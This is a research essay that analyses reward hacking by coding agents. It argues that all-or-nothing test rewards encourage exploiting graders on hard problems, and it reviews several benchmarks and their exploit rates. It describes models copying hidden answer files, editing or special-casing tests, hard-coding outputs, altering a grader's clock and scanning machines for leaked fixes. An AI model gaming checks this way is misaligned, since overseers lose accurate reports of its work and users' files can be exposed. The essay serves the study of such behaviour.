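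A smaller example shows how ordinary training gets stuck. Suppose the policy chooses an action with reward 0.6 90% of the time, one with reward 0 9% of the time, and one with reward 1 the remaining 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.55. The model stores a score for each action, and the probability of choosing an action depends on how its score compares with the others. On average, one update changes each score in proportion to the action's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That product is $0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.045$ for the action with reward 0.6 and $0.01 \times 0.45 = 0.0045$ for the best action. The more common action's score therefore rises ten times as much, and the probability of the best action falls.

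These examples involve no risk, since each action's reward is certain. Training misses the better action because it rarely samples that action. An unreliable gamble is at a further disadvantage because most of its few samples fail.

How much protection this gives depends on the length of training. Li and colleagues' runs, described earlier, each processed about 49,000 groups of 16 rollouts. If one problem in ten offered the gamble above, a whole run would include about 39 groups with a successful gamble. Whether 39 successes are enough to teach the model to gamble depends on how well the behaviour transfers to other problems. A way of editing the test script might work on hundreds of problems, so each success would make the model more likely to try it on all of them. A lucky guess about the degree of a polynomial is little use on other problems. Rare exploits may therefore transfer between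 problems more easily than rare legitimate long shots.

The incentive to gamble can also disappear as the model gets better at solving problems honestly. In the example, gambling is the better strategy only while honest attempts succeed less than 5% of the time. If training on easier problems raises that rate to 10% before the model learns to gamble, gambling is no longer the better strategy.

The reward affects whether a rare gamble survives in the meantime. Under the all-tests-pass reward, when a gamble on this problem fails, every other rollout in its group also fails about 96% of the time. All the advantages are then zero, so training doesn't push the model away from gambling, and the gamble can persist until it succeeds. Under the pass-rate reward, a lone failed gamble among honest rollouts that each earn 0.6 has an advantage of −3.87. With 19 failures for every success, training would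 soon stop the model from gambling.

Some learning algorithms avoid risk even when nobody designs them to. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) studies ε-Greedy, a simple method that usually picks the action with the best average reward so far and occasionally picks one at random. In one example, the safe action always gives a reward of 0, and the risky action gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both average 0, but the probability that the algorithm chooses the safe action approaches 1 over time.

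The cause is an imbalance in the data the algorithm collects. After a run of bad luck, the risky lever looks worse than it is, so the algorithm stops pulling it and rarely gets the data that would correct the estimate. After a run of good luck, the algorithm keeps pulling the lever, and the new data soon correct the overestimate. The resulting bias against the risky lever can persist for a while even when its average reward is higher.

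GRPO doesn't keep a running average for each strategy, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly. But a similar imbalance seems likely with graded rewards, because a few early failures make the model less likely to gamble again, which leaves fewer chances to correct the policy if the gamble was worthwhile. Under the all-tests-pass reward, failures on a hard problem mostly leave the policy unchanged, so early failures do less to offset the incentive to gamble.

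Haupt and Narayanan propose two corrections that make the algorithm risk-neutral under the conditions they study. One gives more weight to rewards from actions the algorithm was unlikely to choose, and the other adds a bonus to the estimates of actions it has rarely tried. A similar bonus in coding agent training would help the model find unusual solutions, but it would apply equally to exploits the model had rarely tried.

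## Whether models exploit graders more often on hard problems

The break-even rule implies that a model that learns from its rewards should exploit the grader more often as its honest success falls, and that the rise should be steepest when partial success earns nothing. Suppose an exploit passes every test 20% of the time and otherwise passes none. On an easy problem, the model's honest programs pass every test 80% of the time and pass 95% of the tests on average. On a hard problem, they pass every test 2% of the time and pass 60% on average. Under the all-tests-pass reward, the exploit earns a quarter as much as honest work on the easy problem and ten times as much on the hard one. Under the pass-rate reward, the exploit earns less than honest work on both problems.

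The prediction assumes that the exploit works equally often on easy and hard problems. It is also about what training rewards, whereas most researchers have tested finished models, whose choices no longer affect their weights. These tests measure habits learned in training, so a model that learned to gamble when honest work was failing should also gamble on hard test problems.

### Harder work with the same exploits available

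*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) made tasks harder to solve honestly while trying to keep the exploits the same. It tested thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek as agents with a command line and Python. The tasks covered data pipelines, log analysis, performance optimization and reconstructing datasets from fragments. Each task had a standard version and a hard version with 2 to 10 times as much data, tighter time and memory limits, and more hidden checks. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones.

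In one task, the agent had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 instead listed the contents of the task folder, found a file of precomputed answers that the instructions never mentioned, and copied the answers in two calls. The table gives the exploit rates of seven of the models.

| Model | Standard version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
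| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, which would be very unlikely if difficulty made no difference. The individual rates are less reliable. Thaman used 10 instances per task family for each model, so even if each instance's six steps count separately, the lowest possible rate above zero for a family would be 1.7%. Some of the reported family rates are as low as 0.4%. The hard versions may also offer slightly more to exploit, because they contain more decoys, which Thaman elsewhere groups with cached answers as material that agents could misuse.

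Thaman's explanation is that models exploit graders when the exploit is simpler than the honest solution. The break-even rule is similar, but it counts only the chance of reward, not the effort. The o3 agent, for example, could probably have solved the log task honestly, but using the file saved it six calls. When Thaman closed off most of the exploits, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved correctly barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Either the models could solve most of the tasks they had exploited without cheating, or their exploits had not been producing correct results.

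Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven, where each step needs the output of the one before. Exploit rates jumped in chains of five. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against hidden data, so the agent can't confirm its own work. Part of the rise is automatic because longer chains have more steps to exploit. An agent with a constant 2% chance of exploiting each step would exploit at least one step in about 4% of two-step chains and 10% of five-step chains. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so the exact length at which exploit rates jump is uncertain.

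Difficulty is easier to control in games. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle. The models were GPT-5-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus. Each could browse a mock file system where the researchers had planted a file with the solution and a copy of the game's source code with a bug. A program recorded whether the model opened the solution file or used the bug, so the count didn't depend on a judge.

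Roth and colleagues set five levels of difficulty by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks to the tower or shuffling the tiles more. None of these changes makes the solution file harder to open. The hack rate rose steadily with difficulty for most combinations of model and game. Each model played each game ten times per level, so every rate moves in steps of 10 percentage points, and the evidence comes from the rise appearing in most of the curves rather than from any single noisy one.

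The pattern holds when one model faces harder tasks, but not when weaker models are compared with stronger ones. In a wider test of 12 models, Roth and colleagues also measured each model's win rate in games where it didn't hack. When the game included a planted solution file, this rate was only 34% for GPT-5.4-mini and 46% for Gemma 4 31B, but neither ever opened the file. Grok 4.1 Fast had a rate of 66% and opened the file in 56% of its runs. A low win rate without hacking evidently isn't enough to make a model hack.

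Program size is a rougher measure of difficulty. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a data-format parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined those features, for example in a database query that joins two tables and also groups and filters the result. Zhao and colleagues measured reward hacking as the difference between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

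The agents passed nearly all the visible tests regardless of task size, but the largest gaps grew with program size. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines.

This is weaker evidence about exploits, because a gap can also come from unfinished work. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" was plainly an exploit, since it looked up memorized test inputs, but a database whose features work separately and fail together may only be badly built. Weaker models had larger gaps, which is consistent with both explanations. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap ($R^2 = 0.21$).

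The agents in *SpecBench* were also trying to raise a pass rate, so each answer they added to a lookup table would raise the score with almost no risk.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

The extreme case is a task that cannot be passed honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created such tasks by changing the tests in two existing benchmarks. In one version, they changed one expected output so that it contradicted the written instructions. In the other, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. A program that follows the instructions must fail, so any program that passes must be exploiting the tests. The collection has 103 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 software repair tasks from SWE-bench, each in both versions.

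If only a full pass counts, a model that only maximized its score would exploit these tests whenever it could. On the repairs with contradictory tests, GPT-5 exploited them 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. With one altered output, GPT-5 exploited the tests 76% of the time on the repairs but only 2.9% of the time on the LiveCodeBench problems.

The prompt told these models to follow the written specification, to stop if they found a faulty test, and not to edit the tests. On the LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, changing only the prompt's wording moved the rate at which GPT-5 exploited the tests from 92% under the loosest prompt to 1% under the strictest. The chance of passing honestly was zero under every prompt, so much of the variation reflects how the model interprets its task rather than its odds of honest success.

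Partial credit would weaken the incentive to exploit incorrect tests on these tasks. If one test in ten is wrong, adding a special case for it raises an otherwise correct program's score by 0.1 under the pass-rate reward and by 1 under the all-tests-pass reward. Zhong and colleagues didn't train models on either reward, so their results don't show whether this tenfold difference would affect how often models exploit the tests.

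One experiment gives some support to the idea that models exploit graders after failing. When agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed, their average exploit rate on the contradictory repairs rose from 33% to 38%. But several submissions also give an agent more chances to make an exploit work, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that failure changed its approach.

### Searching for answers that are not there

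*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reversed this design, using tasks with an honest solution but no working exploit. Eight models, including versions of DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, made three attempts at each of 20 tasks from the Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM projects. The projects had already published a fix for each task. Gui removed all later versions of the code, blocked the network and allowed the agents only to read files and propose a change. Gui then counted attempts to find the published fix, such as searching the project's history for later changes or scanning the rest of the machine for a newer copy.

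Nearly every model made such attempts, typically after an honest effort had stalled. This fits the earlier calculation, in which each failure lowered the chance that another honest attempt would succeed. In one run, a DeepSeek model had to repair a timing error in Linux. It inferred that it might be in a benchmark and that the fix might still be stored somewhere. It searched the history, the network and the file system, found nothing and went back to its own plan.

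Models searched for the answer mostly on the tasks that Gui classed as harder. Gui measures difficulty by the standard deviation of the reward over repeated attempts. No model searched when the task was to correct an email address in a copyright notice or to add a missing label to an image format. Two of the eight models searched on a task with a standard deviation of 0.698, and seven did on a task with one of 1.025.

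This measure is a poor match for the prediction. With a right-or-wrong reward and a success rate of $p$, the standard deviation is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It is highest when the model succeeds half the time and is the same at a success rate of 10% as at 90%. Gui selected tasks that models sometimes solve, so the results provide little evidence about problems that models almost never solve, where the incentive to exploit the grader should be greatest.

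Gui concludes that the models learned to search as a shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. That is plausible, since they kept searching in an environment where nothing could be found, but Gui had no access to their training. Searching also has little downside, since a failed search leaves the honest work intact. Hard tasks don't lead every model to search, however. Claude Opus 4.8, Gui's baseline, never searched for a fix, with the possible exception of a build-configuration task where it inspected installed packages, which Gui considers ordinary engineering.

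METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported successful versions of this behavior in 2025. Gui cites METR's cases in which models copied leaked solutions and graders' answers. Zhong and colleagues cite another METR case, in which models such as o3 altered the clock a grader used to time programs. Such behavior could also do harm outside a test. Gui points out that on a developer's own computer, the models' scans for a newer copy of the code would reach personal files, other projects and stored credentials.

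### High exploit rates on easy problems

Zhong and colleagues, however, found that models exploited the impossible version of a software repair task more often when the original task was easier. They had expected the opposite. They suggest that an agent may need to understand a codebase even to cheat in it, and that gaining this understanding takes longer on a hard task.

This is consistent with the break-even rule. Honest work always fails on the impossible tasks, so a task that was harder in its original form gives no extra reason to exploit. But the exploit's own chance of success probably falls as the code gets more complicated. Difficulty can therefore make both honest work and exploits less likely to succeed, and its net effect depends on which chance falls faster.

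Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found high exploit rates on easy problems too. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its developers or users didn't want. Two used programming problems from LiveCodeBench, one easy problems and the other hard ones. One test in each problem expected a wrong answer. The model had three tries, and after each it saw the expected and actual outputs. They counted an exploit only if the final program passed every test, including the wrong one.

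The three settings with the highest average exploit rates were the easy programming problems, a multiple-choice test that revealed which wrong answer would score highly, and a sales task whose quota could be met only by logging invalid sales.

The counting rule probably explains much of this. A program could hard-code every output, but it is simpler to solve the problem and add a special case for the wrong test. That works only if the rest of the program passes the genuine tests, which takes more skill on a hard problem. Suppose a model tries the special case on 30% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and the rest of its program is right 90% of the time on easy problems and 25% on hard ones. The measured exploit rates would be 27% and 15%, so the rate would be about half as high on hard problems even though the model tried the exploit twice as often there.

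*Countdown-Code* also reports lower exploit rates on a harder benchmark. After training models on the arithmetic puzzle described earlier, its researchers gave them ordinary programming problems with up to three visible tests. A language model checked the resulting programs for hard-coded answers and similar tricks. The table shows what share of the programs that passed the visible tests were exploits.

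| Model after training | HumanEval (easier) | LeetCode (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 10% |

The researchers suggest that exploits are harder to carry out on LeetCode. That explanation is less convincing here, because copying three visible answers into a program takes about the same skill on any problem. The result is even more surprising because they calculated the rate as the share of exploits among programs that pass. Programs without exploits pass less often on harder problems, which should raise that share.

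Simple answers may be part of the reason. One HumanEval problem asks for the largest divisor of a number that is smaller than the number itself. Both visible tests expected 1, and a trained model wrote a program that always returned 1. A constant is probably less likely to pass the visible tests of a LeetCode problem. The two benchmarks also differ in style, so the comparison doesn't isolate difficulty.

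An exploit rate therefore depends on how often a model tries, how often it succeeds and which attempts the researchers count. Gui and Roth's team counted attempts, while Zhong's and Nishimura-Gasparian's teams counted successes. This choice can determine the result. For example, nearly all the hard-coded programs that *X-Coder*'s developers found had failed the hidden tests, so a count based on those tests would have missed them.

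### What reasoning training does to exploit rates

If models learn to exploit graders from checkable rewards, they should do it more often after training on them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, a developer had produced the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning for reasoning, which included math and coding problems with checkable answers. In all four pairs, the second model's average exploit rate was higher than the first's, by 32% to 170%.

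The smallest rise was in a pair of OLMo models, the first of which had already been trained on reasoning traces from other reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1's exploitation rate was 56% higher than DeepSeek-V3's. Across the pairs, exploitation rose on average by 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. This difference would be expected if models carry over habits from their training tasks, but better coding skills could also explain it. Some of the original models made so little progress on the more complicated tasks that they couldn't have exploited them.

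Better skills should also weaken the incentive to exploit graders, since a model that solves more problems honestly has less to gain. The rise in exploit rates suggests that something outweighed this effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't say how much of the rise came from exploits that earned reward in training and how much came from the general style of reasoning that such training produces.

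Thaman found a far larger difference between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose exploit rates on the standard tasks were 0.6% and 13.9%. The gap appeared in all four families of tasks. The two models share an architecture and their initial training on text, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good responses and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. Because all of their later training differed, the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, let alone that of an all-or-nothing reward.

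*Countdown-Code* is more informative because its researchers trained the models and knew the reward. They trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, and two learned to exploit the puzzle. For the others, they tried supervised training first, on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these were exploits, which o4-mini sometimes used when it couldn't find a correct expression. Reinforcement learning then raised the exploit rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to peaks of 80% to 90%.

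Rewriting the puzzle's test works almost every time, so under the break-even rule it beats honest work on any problem the model doesn't solve nearly always. Yet most of the models learned to do it only after seeing examples, which fits the earlier point that training can reinforce only what a model tries. Here, a few demonstrations mattered more than the difficulty of the puzzles.

The timing hints that difficulty still played a part. In two models, exploitation rose sharply when the rate of honest solutions stopped improving. In two others, it rose sharply as that rate fell, though the exploitation could equally have caused the fall, since a model that rewrites the test no longer has to solve the puzzle.

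### Giving the model a way to stop

Some models may exploit a test because they have no other way to finish. Zhong and colleagues tested this by letting agents end a run by reporting a faulty task and asking for human help. On the contradictory software repairs, GPT-5's exploit rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Performance on the original, solvable tasks dropped only slightly.

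Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried something similar in their three settings with impossible tasks. The model could abandon a programming problem or, in a data-entry job, skip an item whose instructions were missing. Exploit rates fell sharply for models from OpenAI and xAI but stayed about the same or rose slightly for the others. The option reduced exploits more in the data-entry job than in the programming problems. With it, the data-entry exploit rate fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model.

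These drops are hard to explain if the models were only maximizing the score. Some developers reward abstention in training, but here stopping earned nothing, and an exploit still had a chance of earning a full pass. GPT-5 and o3 seem to have exploited many of the tests because they interpreted the task as requiring a passing submission, and they usually stopped when given permission. The same models might behave differently in training, where a policy that stops would earn less than one that exploits.

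Direct instructions have a similar effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the specific exploit in each setting, which lowered the rate for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. Roth and colleagues found that forbidding hacks in their games reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. When the prompt threatened to replace the model if it lost, hack rates changed little, and those of Claude and Gemini fell.

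### Difficulty, ability and the shape of the reward

The best evidence for the prediction comes from Thaman's benchmark and Roth's games, where models exploited more when honest work became harder and the exploit stayed about as easy. The contrary results come mostly from tests in which the exploit also got harder or only successful exploits counted. Models therefore probably attempt exploits more often on harder problems when a simple exploit is available, though successful exploits could still be more common on easy ones. *EvilGenie*, the benchmark by Gabor and colleagues that tracked hard-coded programs, doesn't help settle the question because all its problems are hard.

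The evidence that the shape of the reward causes this pattern is much weaker. A model trained on a pass-rate reward might also exploit more on hard problems, because its honest work earns less there than on easy ones. Developers rarely disclose all the rewards they used. Mistral described an all-tests-pass reward for its first Magistral model, but the pair that Nishimura-Gasparian's team tested included version 1.2, which may have been trained differently.

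None of these studies trained the same model on differently shaped rewards and then counted exploits by difficulty. *Countdown-Code* comes closest. It reduced the reward for a detected exploit from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 when training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model most prone to exploiting the puzzle. All three reductions brought the model's exploit rate below 20%, and larger ones lowered it further. The model also kept improving at solving the puzzle.

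The smallest reduction should have left some incentive to exploit the grader. An exploit that always works and earns 0.75 still earns more on average than honest work on any puzzle the model solves less than 75% of the time. In a separate run that began without examples of exploits, the same model ended up solving about 78% of the puzzles honestly. Its success rate must have been lower on the harder puzzles, so exploits could still have earned more than honest work there. *Countdown-Code* doesn't report exploit rates by difficulty, so it isn't clear whether the remaining exploits were on those puzzles.

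A direct experiment would train two copies of one model on the same coding problems, with the same exploit available, and reward one copy only for passing every test and the other for the share of tests it passes. It would measure each copy's honest success rate on every problem in an environment without the exploit, and count both failed and successful exploit attempts. If the exploit worked 20% of the time, as in the opening example, both copies should mostly ignore it on easy problems. On hard problems, the copy that needs a perfect score should use it far more often than the other copy. If both used it equally often on hard problems, something other than the reward's convexity would have to explain why exploitation rises with difficulty.
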